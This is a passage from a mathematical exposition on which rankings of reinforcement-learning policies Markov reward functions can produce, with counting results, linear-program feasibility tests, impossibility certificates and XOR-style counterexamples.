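We can also get the numbers 12 and 8 by turning the reward, as with three policies. In half a turn, every pair of policies swaps places once, and pairs whose joining lines are parallel swap at the same time. So the number of strict orders is twice the number of different directions among the lines joining the points. Four points have six joining lines, so if no two are parallel there are 12 orders. A parallelogram has two pairs of parallel sides, which leaves four directions and eight orders.

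If the four points form a quadrilateral with one pair of parallel sides, the lines joining them have five directions, which gives ten orders. Stanley (2013), in *Valid Orderings of Real Hyperplane Arrangements*, draws the same two cases with four lines in place of the four points. A fifth line, turning about a fixed point, crosses the four lines in 12 different orders if the fixed point is in general position, and in 10 if it lies on a line through two of the points where the four lines cross each other.

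Padrol and Philippe trace the study of these sequences of orders to an 1882 paper by Perrin. They also cite Ungar's theorem that if an even number of points are not all on one line, the lines joining them have at least as many different directions as there are points. Four distinct policies in a plane, not all on one line, therefore have 8, 10 or 12 possible orders.

Two sets of policies can allow the same number of orders but differ in which policies can come first. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) compares the four corners of a quadrilateral with the three corners of a triangle and a point inside it. Both arrangements allow 12 orders, but any corner of the quadrilateral can come first or last, while the point inside the triangle can never do either.

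Deterministic policies are always corners, so the second arrangement needs a policy that randomises. In the two-state environment, one example is the policy that tosses a fair coin at every step. Its visit counts are exactly the average of the rows for π₀₀, π₁₀ and π₁₁, so its return is the average of their returns. It can therefore come only second or third among the four. The other three can still be in any order, which gives 2 × 6 = 12 possible orders.

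### More than two dimensions

Cover puts the general question in terms of an art judge who scores n paintings on d attributes and ranks them by a weighted average of the scores. Here the policies take the place of the paintings, and the rewards take the place of the judge's weights. Cover writes Q(n, d) for the number of orders the judge can produce and proves that

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n Q(n, d − 1)

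with Q(n, 1) = 2, because points on a line have only two orders, and Q(2, d) = 2.

The reward vectors in d dimensions that produce the same order form a cone. Flat walls separate the cones, and on each wall two policies tie. Adding a new policy to n existing ones adds n walls, one for its tie with each of them. Each new wall has d − 1 dimensions, and the old walls divide it into Q(n, d − 1) pieces, where Q(n, d − 1) is the number of possible orders of n points in d − 1 dimensions. Each piece cuts one old cone in two, so each new wall adds Q(n, d − 1) orders. Two new walls never cross inside an old cone, because where the new policy ties with two others, those two also tie with each other, and that happens only on an old wall. The n new walls therefore add n Q(n, d − 1) orders.

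The recurrence gives these values:

| Policies | All strict orders | Possible in a plane | Possible in three dimensions | Possible in four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 72 | 120 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | 172 | 480 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 42 | 352 | 1,512 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 56 | 646 | 3,976 |

In a plane, the formula is n(n − 1). For three dimensions, *Third column of A071223* (Sloane, 2003), an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the same values with the formula (3n⁴ − 10n³ + 9n² − 2n + 24)/12.

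Cover's theorem is about points in general position, which the paper defines as no three on a line, no four in a plane and so on, up to the dimension of the space. The count is exact only if there are also no parallel lines between pairs of points or similar coincidences. For example, the corners of a parallelogram are in general position in the plane, but they allow only 8 orders instead of 12. For points with such coincidences, Q(n, d) is an upper limit, since coincidences can only merge walls or reduce the number of pieces the walls create.

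The number of possible orders can fall well below the limit. One of Stanley's examples counts the orders in which a line through a fixed point inside a cube can cross the six planes that contain the cube's faces. This is equivalent to ordering six points in three dimensions, for which the limit is 172. There are 48 orders if the fixed point is the centre of the cube, 96 if it is halfway between the centre and one face, and 136 if it is in a general position.

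An environment with three states and two actions has eight deterministic policies, whose visit counts lie in a space of at most three dimensions. Reward functions can therefore produce at most 646 of the 40,320 strict orders, or about 1.6 per cent. The actual number is always lower, because the four policies that take action 0 in the first state lie in a plane. If we start with those four and add the others one at a time, the limit on the number of orders starts at 12 instead of 24 and ends at 634. Five other groups of four policies also share an action in some state, which lowers the number further.

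Cover also gives the share of possible orders as a probability. The share in d dimensions equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails when tossing n − 2 coins that land heads with probability 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. For eight policies in three dimensions, this is the probability that six coins show at most two tails, when on average they show almost five. Each further policy adds a coin that nearly always lands tails, so the share soon becomes tiny unless the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as the number of policies. With ten states and two actions, the 1,024 deterministic policies lie in at most ten dimensions, and reward functions can produce fewer than 10⁴⁷ of their more than 10²⁶³⁹ strict orders. That is too many to list, but a linear program can test whether any given order is possible.

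### Three independent decisions

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a household robot that decides separately whether to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. We can model this as an environment with three states and two actions, in which the robot visits the rooms in a fixed rotation and either cleans or skips each one. The eight deterministic policies correspond to the corners of a box.

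Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the amounts that cleaning each room adds to the return, compared with skipping it. These can be any numbers, positive or negative. Cairns's *On Permutations Induced by Linear Value Functions* studies the same problem for sets of objects with additive values, and reduces it to the case 0 < v₁ < v₂ < v₃. If a value is negative, swapping the labels "clean" and "skip" for that room makes it positive, which accounts for the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of signs. Numbering the rooms from smallest value to largest then accounts for the 6 ways to order the three values.

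In the reduced case, the three worst policies, from the bottom up, are cleaning nothing, cleaning only room 1 and cleaning only room 2. The three best, from the top down, are cleaning all three rooms, cleaning rooms 2 and 3 and cleaning rooms 1 and 3. The order of the remaining two depends on whether room 3 alone is worth more than rooms 1 and 2 together, so there are two possible orders. Reward functions can therefore produce 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 of the 40,320 strict orders, about a quarter of one per cent. If cleaning a room is always worth more than skipping it, the signs are fixed and only 12 orders are possible.

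For four decisions, Cairns finds 14 orders in the reduced case. Multiplying these by the 16 patterns of signs and the 24 ways to number the rooms gives 5,376 orders, out of about 21 trillion. For five decisions, the OEIS entry *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements* gives 516 orders in the reduced case, which makes 1,981,440 in total, out of more than 10³⁵.

These limits come from treating the decisions as separate actions, each with its own reward. If the robot instead chose one of the eight combinations of rooms in a single step, the environment would be a bandit with eight actions. The designer could then set a reward for each combination and produce any of the 40,320 orders.

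## Testing one ordering and finding a reward function for it

A designer with one ranking in mind needs to know only whether a reward function can produce it. Abel and colleagues prove that a computer can determine this for any finite environment, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of comparisons in the ranking. Their method is a linear program, which searches for numbers that maximize a linear quantity while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. If a suitable reward function exists, the program finds one. If none exists, a set of weights on the comparisons can prove it, and anyone can check the proof by hand.

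### The procedure

The first step is to compute each policy's visit counts, F(s, a) = π(a | s) d(s). Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes a in s, and d(s) is the discounted number of visits to s. The equations for achievable visit counts, one per state, determine d.

The next step is to list the policies from best to worst and subtract each policy's visit counts from those of the policy just above it. With n policies, this gives n − 1 difference vectors, D₁ to Dₙ₋₁. The gap in return between neighbours is R · Dᵢ, and R produces this ranking exactly when every gap is positive. Policies further apart need no separate check, because the gap between them is a sum of these positive gaps.

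The linear program then chooses the rewards and one extra number, ε:

maximise ε

subject to R · Dᵢ ≥ ε for every i, and −1 ≤ R(s, a) ≤ 1 for every s and a

The solution makes ε, the smallest gap, as large as the bounds allow. If ε is positive, R realises the ordering, and if it is zero, no reward function does. It can't be negative, because setting every reward to zero gives ε = 0.

The ε is needed to rule out that all-zero reward function. Linear programs use weak inequalities, and a program that required only R · Dᵢ ≥ 0 could return all zeros, which satisfies every condition but makes all the policies tie. Abel and colleagues point this out and require a minimum gap between policies that should not tie.

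The program bounds the rewards because doubling every reward doubles every gap. Without bounds, ε could grow forever whenever the ordering is possible, and the program would have no maximum. The bounds rule out no orderings, since a designer can always scale a reward function down to fit. Abel and colleagues' pseudocode for the related task of picking out a set of acceptable policies maximises ε but lists no bounds, so anyone implementing it has to add them. Fixing the gap at 1 and leaving the rewards unbounded also works.

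The same program handles ties and incomplete rankings. A tie becomes the equation R · D = 0, and a pair of policies the designer doesn't care about adds no condition.

### A possible ordering

Suppose the designer of the two-state example wants π₁₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₀ > π₀₁. The differences are

D₁ = F(π₁₀) − F(π₁₁) = (0, 0.5, 1, −1.5)

D₂ = F(π₁₁) − F(π₀₀) = (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5)

D₃ = F(π₀₀) − F(π₀₁) = (0.5, 0, 0.5, −1)

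The rewards (0, 4, 2, 0) realise this ordering, with returns of 6, 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting 2 from each reward and halving the result fits them between −1 and 1, which gives (−1, 1, 0, −1) and gaps of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 between successive returns. The linear program raises the smallest gap slightly, to 0.6, with rewards (−1, 1, 1, −0.6) and returns of 2, −0.4, −1 and −1.6.

We can check by hand that 0.6 is the maximum. The vector 0.4D₂ + 0.6D₃ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0). When all rewards are between −1 and 1, its dot product with R is at most 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. That dot product is a weighted average of the last two gaps, so the smaller of them can't exceed 0.6.

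### Certificates of impossibility

Any weighted average of the differences limits the smallest gap in this way. If some weighted average is the zero vector, the limit is zero and the ordering is impossible. A certificate of impossibility is a set of weights that does this: none of them negative, not all of them zero, and

w₁D₁ + … + wₙ₋₁Dₙ₋₁ = 0

For example, suppose the designer wants π₀₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₁₀. The differences are now (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5), (−1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and (1, −1, −1, 1). With weights 1, 2 and 0.5, they add up to zero in every column. In the first column, 1.5 − 2 + 0.5 = 0. So under every reward function, the top gap plus twice the middle gap plus half the bottom gap is zero. If all three gaps were positive, this sum would be positive too, so no reward function gives this ordering.

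Gordan's theorem guarantees that a certificate exists whenever no reward function does. For any finite list of vectors, either some R has a positive dot product with all of them or some weighted average of them is zero, but never both. *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* (2015) uses the theorem for a problem of the same form in machine learning, where an algorithm should stop with either a rule that separates two classes of data or a proof that no such rule exists.

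To prove Gordan's theorem, take the weighted average of the differences that is closest to the origin and call it R. If R is zero, its weights are a certificate. If it isn't, R itself is a reward function that realises the ordering. To see why, suppose some R · Dᵢ were smaller than R · R. Moving a little way from R towards Dᵢ would then give a weighted average closer to the origin, which is impossible because R is the closest. So every gap R · Dᵢ is at least R · R, which is positive.

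When the visit counts satisfy only one dependence, as in the two-state example, a quicker test is to keep a running total of the policies' coefficients in that dependence, in the order of the ranking. For π₀₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₁ > π₁₀, the coefficients are 1, 1, −1.5 and −0.5, and the running totals are 1, 2, 0.5 and 0. The first three totals are the weights of the certificate. For the possible ordering, π₁₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₀ > π₀₁, the totals are −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0. They change sign, so there is no certificate. The running totals give the weights because each policy's coefficient in the sum w₁D₁ + … + wₙ₋₁Dₙ₋₁ is the weight just below it in the ranking minus the weight just above it.

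A certificate that a ranking is impossible can be short even if the ranking is very long. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in a D-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most D + 1 of those points. The differences lie in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is 30 for ten states and four actions. A ranking of all the deterministic policies then has 1,048,575 neighbouring pairs, but if the ranking is impossible, at most 31 of them are needed to prove it.

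### The same test in the theory of probability

Mathematicians worked out this test decades ago for a question about probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti asked when a person's ranking of events by likelihood, made without numbers, agrees with some assignment of probabilities. An event is a set of basic outcomes, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The outcomes' probabilities correspond to rewards, and a list of ones and zeros recording which outcomes belong to the event corresponds to visit counts.

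De Finetti proposed that adding the same new outcomes to two events should not change which of them is more likely. According to Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, de Finetti conjectured that if a ranking of events follows this consistency rule and a few more basic ones, then some assignment of probabilities agrees with it. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted the conjecture with a ranking of the 32 subsets of five outcomes. The conjecture is true for four outcomes or fewer.

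Their counterexample is also a ranking of policies. Give the cleaning robot of the previous section five rooms instead of three, and suppose the designer's ranking includes these four comparisons, which Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, list for five numbered elements:

| Better | Worse |
|---|---|
| clean 1 and 3 | clean 2, 4 and 5 |
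| clean 2 and 4 | clean 1 and 5 |
| clean 2 and 5 | clean 3 and 4 |
| clean 4 and 5 | clean 2 |

Rooms 1 and 3 appear once in each column, and rooms 2, 4 and 5 appear twice in each. The two columns have the same total value whatever the rooms are worth, so no choice of room values can satisfy all four comparisons. But Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg extended these comparisons to a complete ranking that obeys de Finetti's rule, under which adding the same room to both sets never reverses a preference. A designer who checked only that rule would miss the problem.

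Checking only small groups of comparisons can also miss an impossible ranking. Conder and Slinko study how many different comparisons it may take to refute one. For rankings of the subsets of n elements, n + 1 are always enough, as Carathéodory's theorem would suggest, since the vectors have n entries. Four are enough for five elements, and five are enough for six. Peter Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 are always enough for five or more elements, but Conder and Slinko constructed an impossible ranking for seven elements that no set of six or fewer comparisons can refute.

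In 1964 the logician Dana Scott stated the complete condition in terms of linear algebra. Snow notes that Scott credited Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with the essential idea. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains that Scott's lemma applies to a ranking of any finite set of vectors with rational entries, not only lists of ones and zeros, so it covers visit counts as long as the discount factor and all the probabilities are rational. The ranking comes from a set of rewards unless there are two equally long lists of policies, with repeats allowed, that have the same total visit counts, where each policy in the first list ranks at least as high as its partner in the second and at least one ranks higher.

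The lists are certificates with whole-number weights. Doubling the weights 1, 2 and 0.5 gives 2, 4 and 1. The better list then contains π₀₀ twice, π₁₁ four times and π₀₁ once. The other list contains their partners, which are π₁₁ twice, π₀₁ four times and π₁₀ once. Both lists have total visit counts of (4, 2, 1, 7).

Snow explains what is wrong with such a ranking using a series of bets. From each pair of bets, a person picks the one that seems more likely to pay, but the chosen bets together always pay exactly as much as the rejected ones. Similarly, suppose the designer can have a policy drawn at random from either list of seven. The designer should prefer the list whose policies each rank above their partners in the other list. But the two random draws have the same visit counts, so they tie under every Markov reward function.

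### The cost of a long ranking

Abel and colleagues estimate that the time to compute visit counts grows roughly as N and the time to solve the linear program as N³, where N is the number of comparisons, states or actions, whichever is largest. This is fast for a ranking that someone has written down. But the time is polynomial in the length of the ranking, and a full ranking of the deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 30 states and two actions, it would contain more than a billion entries.

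Often the designer doesn't need all the comparisons. If the only requirement is that one deterministic policy, which reaches every state, should beat all the other deterministic ones, the designer only has to compare it with the policies that differ from it in a single state. This is enough because the policy improvement theorem implies that if a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it. With ten states and four actions, the designer makes 30 comparisons instead of 1,048,575. Abel and colleagues use the same idea for sets of acceptable policies.

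### Rewards restricted to fixed values

The linear program requires that rewards can be any number. Designers often prefer a few fixed values, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else, but this restriction can rule out many orders. In the two-state example, each of the 16 ways to assign rewards of 0 or 1 to the four state-action pairs leaves at least two of the four deterministic policies tied, so none of the 12 possible strict orders can be realised. Allowing −1 as well makes all 12 realisable. For instance, (−1, 1, 0, −1) realises π₁₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₀ > π₀₁.

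Restricting rewards to finitely many fixed values also makes the search hard. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether such rewards can satisfy a list of comparisons is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem in NP, a large class that includes many problems with no known polynomial-time method.

The proof turns a known NP-hard problem, a version of 3-SAT, into a ranking of policies. The problem consists of variables that can each be true or false and a list of clauses. Some clauses require at least one of three variables to be true, and the rest require at least one of three to be false. The question is whether some choice of values satisfies every clause.

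The corresponding environment has one decision, at the start. Each action leads at random to one of several final states, and each final state has a reward of 0 or 1. Each policy is one action, so its return is the average reward of the final states it may lead to. The ranking is built up in four steps:

- An action "low" leads to one final state and an action "high" to another. Ranking high above low forces their rewards to be 1 and 0.
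- For each variable v there are two more final states, "v is true" and "v is false", and an action that leads to each with probability one half. Ranking this action strictly between low and high forces exactly one of the two states to have reward 1. The rewards now record a choice of true or false for every variable.
- For a clause that requires a true variable, an action leads with equal probability to the three "is true" states. Ranking it above low forces at least one of them to have reward 1.
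- For a clause that requires a false variable, an action also leads to the three "is true" states, but it must rank below high. At least one of them then has reward 0.

Rewards of 0 and 1 can produce these comparisons exactly when the clauses can all be satisfied together, so a fast test for the ranking would also be a fast test for the clauses. If the rewards can be any numbers, a reward of 0.5 for every final state except those of low and high satisfies all the comparisons, whatever the clauses are.

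### Orderings that are only just possible

An ordering can pass the test and still be of little use, because the gaps between the policies' values are tiny or the rewards are enormous. For example, suppose three policies have visit counts F₁, F₂ and F₃ that are almost collinear, with F₂ at a distance d from the line through F₁ and F₃. If the point on that line nearest to F₂ lies between F₁ and F₃, any reward vector that puts π₂ first by a margin m must have length at least m/d.

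P is a weighted average of F₁ and F₃, so R · P is at most the larger of J(π₁) and J(π₃). If π₂ leads both other policies by at least m, its return must therefore exceed R · P by at least m. That excess is R · (F₂ − P), which is at most the length of R times d, so R must have length at least m/d. This limit is exact, because a reward vector of length m/d that points from P towards F₂ gives π₂ a lead of m. With d = 0.001, a lead of 1 needs a reward vector of length at least 1,000. If there are four state-action pairs, at least one reward must then have an absolute value of 500 or more.

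In the two-state example, π₀₁ lies 0.5 from the line through π₀₀ and π₁₁. The rewards (1, −1, −1, 1), which have length 2, put it first by 1, with a return of 2 against 1 for both π₀₀ and π₁₁. A higher discount factor leaves π₀₁'s distance from the line at 0.5 but moves π₀₀ and π₁₁ much further apart, so the triangle formed by the three policies becomes very flat. With γ = 0.99, the same rewards give returns of 100 for π₀₁ and 99 for the other two, and no rewards between −1 and 1 give π₀₁ a larger lead. A learning algorithm would have to detect a difference of one per cent to identify π₀₁ as the best.

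Small gaps also mean that small errors in the visit counts can change the order, which matters if the designer estimates those counts from simulated runs. For the ordering π₁₀ > π₁₁ > π₀₀ > π₀₁, the smallest gap could be made no larger than 0.6. The rewards that achieve this still produce the right order if the absolute errors in each difference vector add up to less than 0.6. Errors that add up to exactly 0.6 can make the ordering impossible. For example, subtracting (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) from both D₂ and D₃ makes 0.4D₂ + 0.6D₃ equal zero, which is a certificate that no reward function produces the ordering. *Towards A Deeper Geometric, Analytic and Algorithmic Understanding of Margins* (2014) connects margins of this kind with "radius theorems", which measure how much a problem's data can change before a solution stops existing.

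Solvers can also be unreliable near that point, because most round their numbers and treat very small values as zero. They may report a tiny positive optimum as zero, or the reverse. *Margins, Kernels and Non-linear Smoothed Perceptrons* describes a simple iterative method, going back to John von Neumann, for which the bound on the number of steps grows with the inverse square of the margin. But either answer is easy to check with exact fractions. A proposed reward function is correct if it puts the returns in the right order, and a proposed certificate is correct if the weighted differences add up to exactly zero.

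### One reward function for several environments

A designer who doesn't know exactly how the environment behaves may want one reward function that gives the right ranking in each of several candidate environments. If the candidates have the same states and actions, Abel and colleagues put the conditions from all of them into one linear program, with one set of rewards. The program finds a reward function that works in every candidate, if one exists.

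There may be no single reward function that produces a given ranking in several environments, even if each environment allows the ranking on its own. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments. In both, the agent moves from a start state to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In the first environment, action a₁ then keeps the agent where it is and a₂ switches it between s₁ and s₂. In the second, these effects are swapped. The acceptable policies are those that take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, so they settle in s₁ in the first environment and in s₂ in the second. If rewards depend only on the state, s₁ must have the higher reward in the first environment and s₂ in the second, so no single reward function works for both.

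That example depends on restricting rewards to states. With actions included, a reward of 1 for taking a₁ in s₁ or a₂ in s₂, and 0 for everything else, works in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts exist even when rewards may depend on actions, and three policies in the two-state example are enough to show that they do.

Let the second environment be the two-state example with the effects of the actions swapped, so that action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 to state 0. The designer wants the policy that tosses a fair coin at every step to rank above both π₀₀ and π₁₁. The relevant visit counts are:

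| Policy | Original environment | Swapped environment |
|---|---|---|
| π₀₀ | (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 1.5, 0) |
| π₁₁ | (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) | (0, 1.5, 0, 0.5) |
| Coin at every step | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The three policies are not collinear in either environment, so each environment alone allows all six strict orders. For example, the rewards (0, 1, 1, 0) put the coin-tosser first in the original environment, with a return of 1 against 0.5 for each of the other two, and (1, 0, 0, 1) does the same in the swapped environment. No single reward function does both. The four vectors for π₀₀ and π₁₁, two from each environment, add up to (2, 2, 2, 2), which is four times the coin-tosser's vector. Under any single reward function, the coin-tosser's return is therefore the average of the other four returns and can't be higher than all of them. The certificate gives equal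 weight to four comparisons, two from each environment, so a designer who tested the environments separately would not find it.

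## Orderings that no Markov reward function gives in any environment

The linear program can test any ordering, but a designer can recognize some orderings that no Markov reward function can produce without computing visit counts. Some of these orderings rank two policies differently even though the policies behave identically in every state they reach. In others, the right action in one state depends on what the policy does in another.

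### States that neither policy reaches

Policies that differ only in states they never reach have the same visit counts, so no reward function can rank one above another. In the earlier two-state example by Abel and colleagues, the designer wants to accept one of two such policies and reject the other.

When the discount factor is above zero, two policies tie under every reward function only if they agree in every state they reach. A policy's visit counts determine how it acts in any state s it reaches, because it takes action a there with probability F(s, a) divided by the total of the counts for s. Two policies with the same visit counts therefore reach the same states and act the same way in all of them. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the equivalent statement that two policies have the same visit counts exactly when they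 give every sequence of states and actions the same probability.

A designer can check for this failure by finding every state that one policy reaches and comparing the two policies' actions there. If the actions all match, the second policy reaches the same states, and the two policies tie.

Bowling and colleagues do not count such a preference as a goal. They assume that a designer prefers one policy to another because of the histories the policies produce, and here the histories are the same. A designer might still care, for example because the agent may later run in an environment where it reaches the state. If the agent has a small chance of starting in that state, a reward function can separate the policies, but only slightly. Suppose the two-state example starts in state 1 with probability δ and otherwise in state 0. Then F(π₀₀) − F(π₀₁) = (δ, 0, δ, −2δ), so rewards between −1 and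 1 can separate the two policies by at most 4δ.

### Opposite actions in two states

Suppose a delivery robot uses two corridors, x and y, and can keep left or right in each. The designer wants it to keep to the same side in both, but doesn't mind which side. There are four policies, LL, LR, RL and RR, which differ only in what the robot does in the corridors. LR, for example, keeps left in x and right in y. The designer wants LL and RR to rank above LR and RL, but no Markov reward function can produce this ordering.

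Abel and colleagues use a version that is slightly easier to prove, in which the policies with opposite actions, LR and RL, should beat LL and RR. They compare it to XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Swapping the names "left" and "right" in corridor y turns either version into the other.

The proof uses a standard idea from policy improvement, the advantage of an action. For a policy π, let A(s, a) be the expected return from taking a once in s and then following π, minus the expected return from following π straight away. For any other policy π′ with visit counts F′,

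J(π′) − J(π) = Σₛ,ₐ F′(s, a) A(s, a)

To see why, let the agent follow π′ for the first t steps and π after that. Raising t by one changes the expected return by γᵗ times the average advantage of the action that π′ takes at step t. As t grows from zero, the return moves from J(π) to J(π′), and the changes add up to the sum on the right.

Now take π = LR and suppose that it beats both LL and RR. RR differs from LR only in x, so all but one of the terms in its sum are zero:

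J(RR) − J(LR) = F_RR(x, right) A(x, right)

The left side is negative and visit counts never are, so A(x, right) is negative. LL differs from LR only in y, so A(y, left) is negative for the same reason. RL takes both of these actions:

J(RL) − J(LR) = F_RL(x, right) A(x, right) + F_RL(y, left) A(y, left)

Neither term can be positive. Both are zero only if RL reaches neither corridor, but then none of the four policies would, so all four would tie. So RL is strictly worse than LR. If RL also beat LL and RR, the same argument starting from RL would make LR strictly worse than RL. These can't both be true, so LR and RL can't both beat LL and RR.

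The proof holds for any environment, whatever its transitions and discount factor. It rules out the four strict orders that put LR and RL in the top two places. Swapping the names L and R in y shows that the four with LL and RR in the top two places are also impossible. Together, these are 8 of the 24 strict orders of any four such policies.

Every other order is possible in some environment. The two-state example rules out four more orders, but all four are possible in the swapped environment of the previous section, where action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 to state 0. One of the four is π₀₁ > π₁₁ > π₁₀ > π₀₀, which the rewards (−4, −1, 0, 7) produce in the swapped environment, with returns of 3, 2, −1 and −2.

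The conflict is easiest to see when both actions always take the agent to the other state, as in an environment from *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. LR beats LL only if right has a higher reward than left in state y, and RL beats RR only if left has a higher reward than right in state y. When actions affect where the agent goes, the same conflict is between advantages instead of rewards.

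Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to one of their axioms, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. The step can weaken or erase the preference, but can't reverse it. In the XOR task, the designer prefers going right in y after going left in x, and going left in y after going right in x, so one of these first steps would have to reverse the preference.

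This restriction is closely tied to the convenience of Markov rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that much of the history of rewards has more to do with computation than with what rewards can express, since Markov rewards suit dynamic programming. Dynamic programming finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow, whatever the agent did earlier. This fails if the best action in y depends on the choice in x, unless the state includes that choice.

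### Why three of the policies determine the fourth

The equations in the proof also show that the visit counts of the four policies always lie in one plane. Assume that the four vectors are distinct, and use the single-state comparisons to replace the two advantages in the equation for RL:

J(RL) − J(LR) = p[J(RR) − J(LR)] + q[J(LL) − J(LR)]

Here p is F_RL(x, right)/F_RR(x, right), and q is F_RL(y, left)/F_LL(y, left). Neither depends on the rewards, so the equation holds with the same p and q under every reward function. The visit-count vectors therefore satisfy it too. The vector for RL lies in the plane through the other three, so at most 12 of the 24 orders are possible in any environment.

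In the two-state example, π₁₀ takes action 1 in state 0 twice as often as π₁₁ does, and action 0 in state 1 twice as often as π₀₀ does. So p and q are both 2, and J(π₁₀) = 2J(π₁₁) + 2J(π₀₀) − 3J(π₀₁), which is the dependence found earlier.

We can also write the equation as

J(RL) + (p + q − 1) J(LR) = p J(RR) + q J(LL)

p + q is always greater than 1. Otherwise RL's visit counts would be a weighted average of the other three vectors, which is impossible because the visit counts of a deterministic policy are a corner of the polytope. All the coefficients are therefore positive, so some mixture of LR and RL has the same visit counts as some mixture of LL and RR. In the plane, these shared visit counts are the point where the diagonals of a quadrilateral cross.

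Larger environments contain many such groups of four policies. With ten states and two actions, there are 45 ways to choose the two states where the policies differ and 256 ways to fix the actions in the other eight, which makes 11,520 groups. In each group, at least half of the possible orders of the four policies cannot come from any Markov reward function.

The same substitution works for policies that differ only in which of two actions they take in each of n states. The returns of one policy and of the n policies that differ from it in a single state determine the returns of all 2ⁿ policies, provided that each of those n policies reaches the state where it differs. Ortner (2006), in *A Short Note on Stationary Distributions of Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, finds the same number, n + 1, for the long-run average reward per step.

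### Sets of acceptable policies

Designers often have a list of policies they would accept rather than a full ranking. Abel and colleagues call this a "set of acceptable policies" and consider two ways for a reward function to express it. The exact-tie criterion requires all acceptable policies to tie for the highest return and every other deterministic policy to earn less. The near-optimal criterion allows acceptable policies to earn different returns, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one.

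A designer can check the exact-tie criterion without computing anything. The designer lists, for each state, the actions that acceptable policies take there, counting only policies that reach the state. Under this criterion, a Markov reward function can express the set of acceptable policies exactly when the set contains every deterministic policy that takes only listed actions in the states it reaches.

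This condition is necessary because if a reward function makes all the acceptable policies optimal, each of them takes a best action in every state it reaches, so every collected action is a best action in its state. Any policy that takes only collected actions in the states it reaches is then optimal too, and must be in the set. The condition is sufficient because a reward function can give collected actions 0 and all other actions −1. Acceptable policies then earn 0, and any policy outside the set earns less than 0 because it takes an uncollected action in some state it reaches.

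*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives a version of this test that includes stochastic policies. A set of policies is the optimal set for some reward function exactly when one can list allowed actions for each state so that the set consists of all policies that take only those actions. This version does not consider unreached states.

In the XOR task, the acceptable policies LR and RL between them take both actions in both states. If they reach both states, all four policies pass the test, so a set that contains only two of them is not expressible. This is the example with which Abel and colleagues prove that some sets of acceptable policies, and therefore some orderings, are beyond any Markov reward function. They also use it for orderings of fixed-length runs. Suppose every run visits x and then y. The returns of the two runs with opposite actions add up to

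R(x, left) + R(x, right) + γ[R(y, left) + R(y, right)]

and so do the returns of the two runs with the same action. The first pair therefore can't both beat the second pair.

They add that no Markov reward function can express the XOR task even if the designer can also choose the transitions or the discount factor. Their proof only restates this claim, but the claim follows from the argument from advantages. That argument also confirms their guess that such tasks exist whenever there are at least two states and two actions, because the designer can fix the actions in all states but two.

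Another of their examples is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction. The acceptable policies are "always left", "always up", "always right" and "always down", and no reward function makes these four better than all others. The reason depends on where the agent starts. If it can start in any square, the four policies take all four actions in every square, so every policy passes the test, including ones that zigzag. If it always starts in the same square, "always up" reaches only the squares directly above it, and up is the only collected action there, so an agent that sets off upwards has to keep going up. Some unacceptable policies still pass the test, but they differ from the acceptable four only in squares they never reach. With a fixed start, a reward function can therefore make an agent move in a straight line without favouring any direction.

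When three of the four policies are acceptable, a Markov reward function can meet the near-optimal criterion but not the exact-tie criterion. Suppose the designer of the two-state example accepts every policy except π₁₁. If π₀₀, π₀₁ and π₁₀ all tie, then by the equation in the previous subsection π₁₁ has the same return, so the exact-tie criterion fails. A reward of 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1 meets the near-optimal criterion, because it gives π₀₀ a return of 2, π₀₁ and π₁₀ a return of 1 each, and π₁₁ a return of 0.

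The XOR task fails even the near-optimal criterion. Miura shows that a reward function can put all the acceptable policies above all the unacceptable ones exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable policies' visit counts equals a weighted average of the unacceptable ones'. In the XOR task, two such averages are always equal, at the point where the diagonals cross.

### Long-run average reward

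These failures also occur without discounting. In *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes*, Ortner studies the average reward per step over an endless run, in environments where every policy can lead from any state to any other. If LR has a higher average reward than both LL and RR, then RL has a lower average reward than at least one of LL and RR. If three of the four policies have the same average reward, the fourth has it too.

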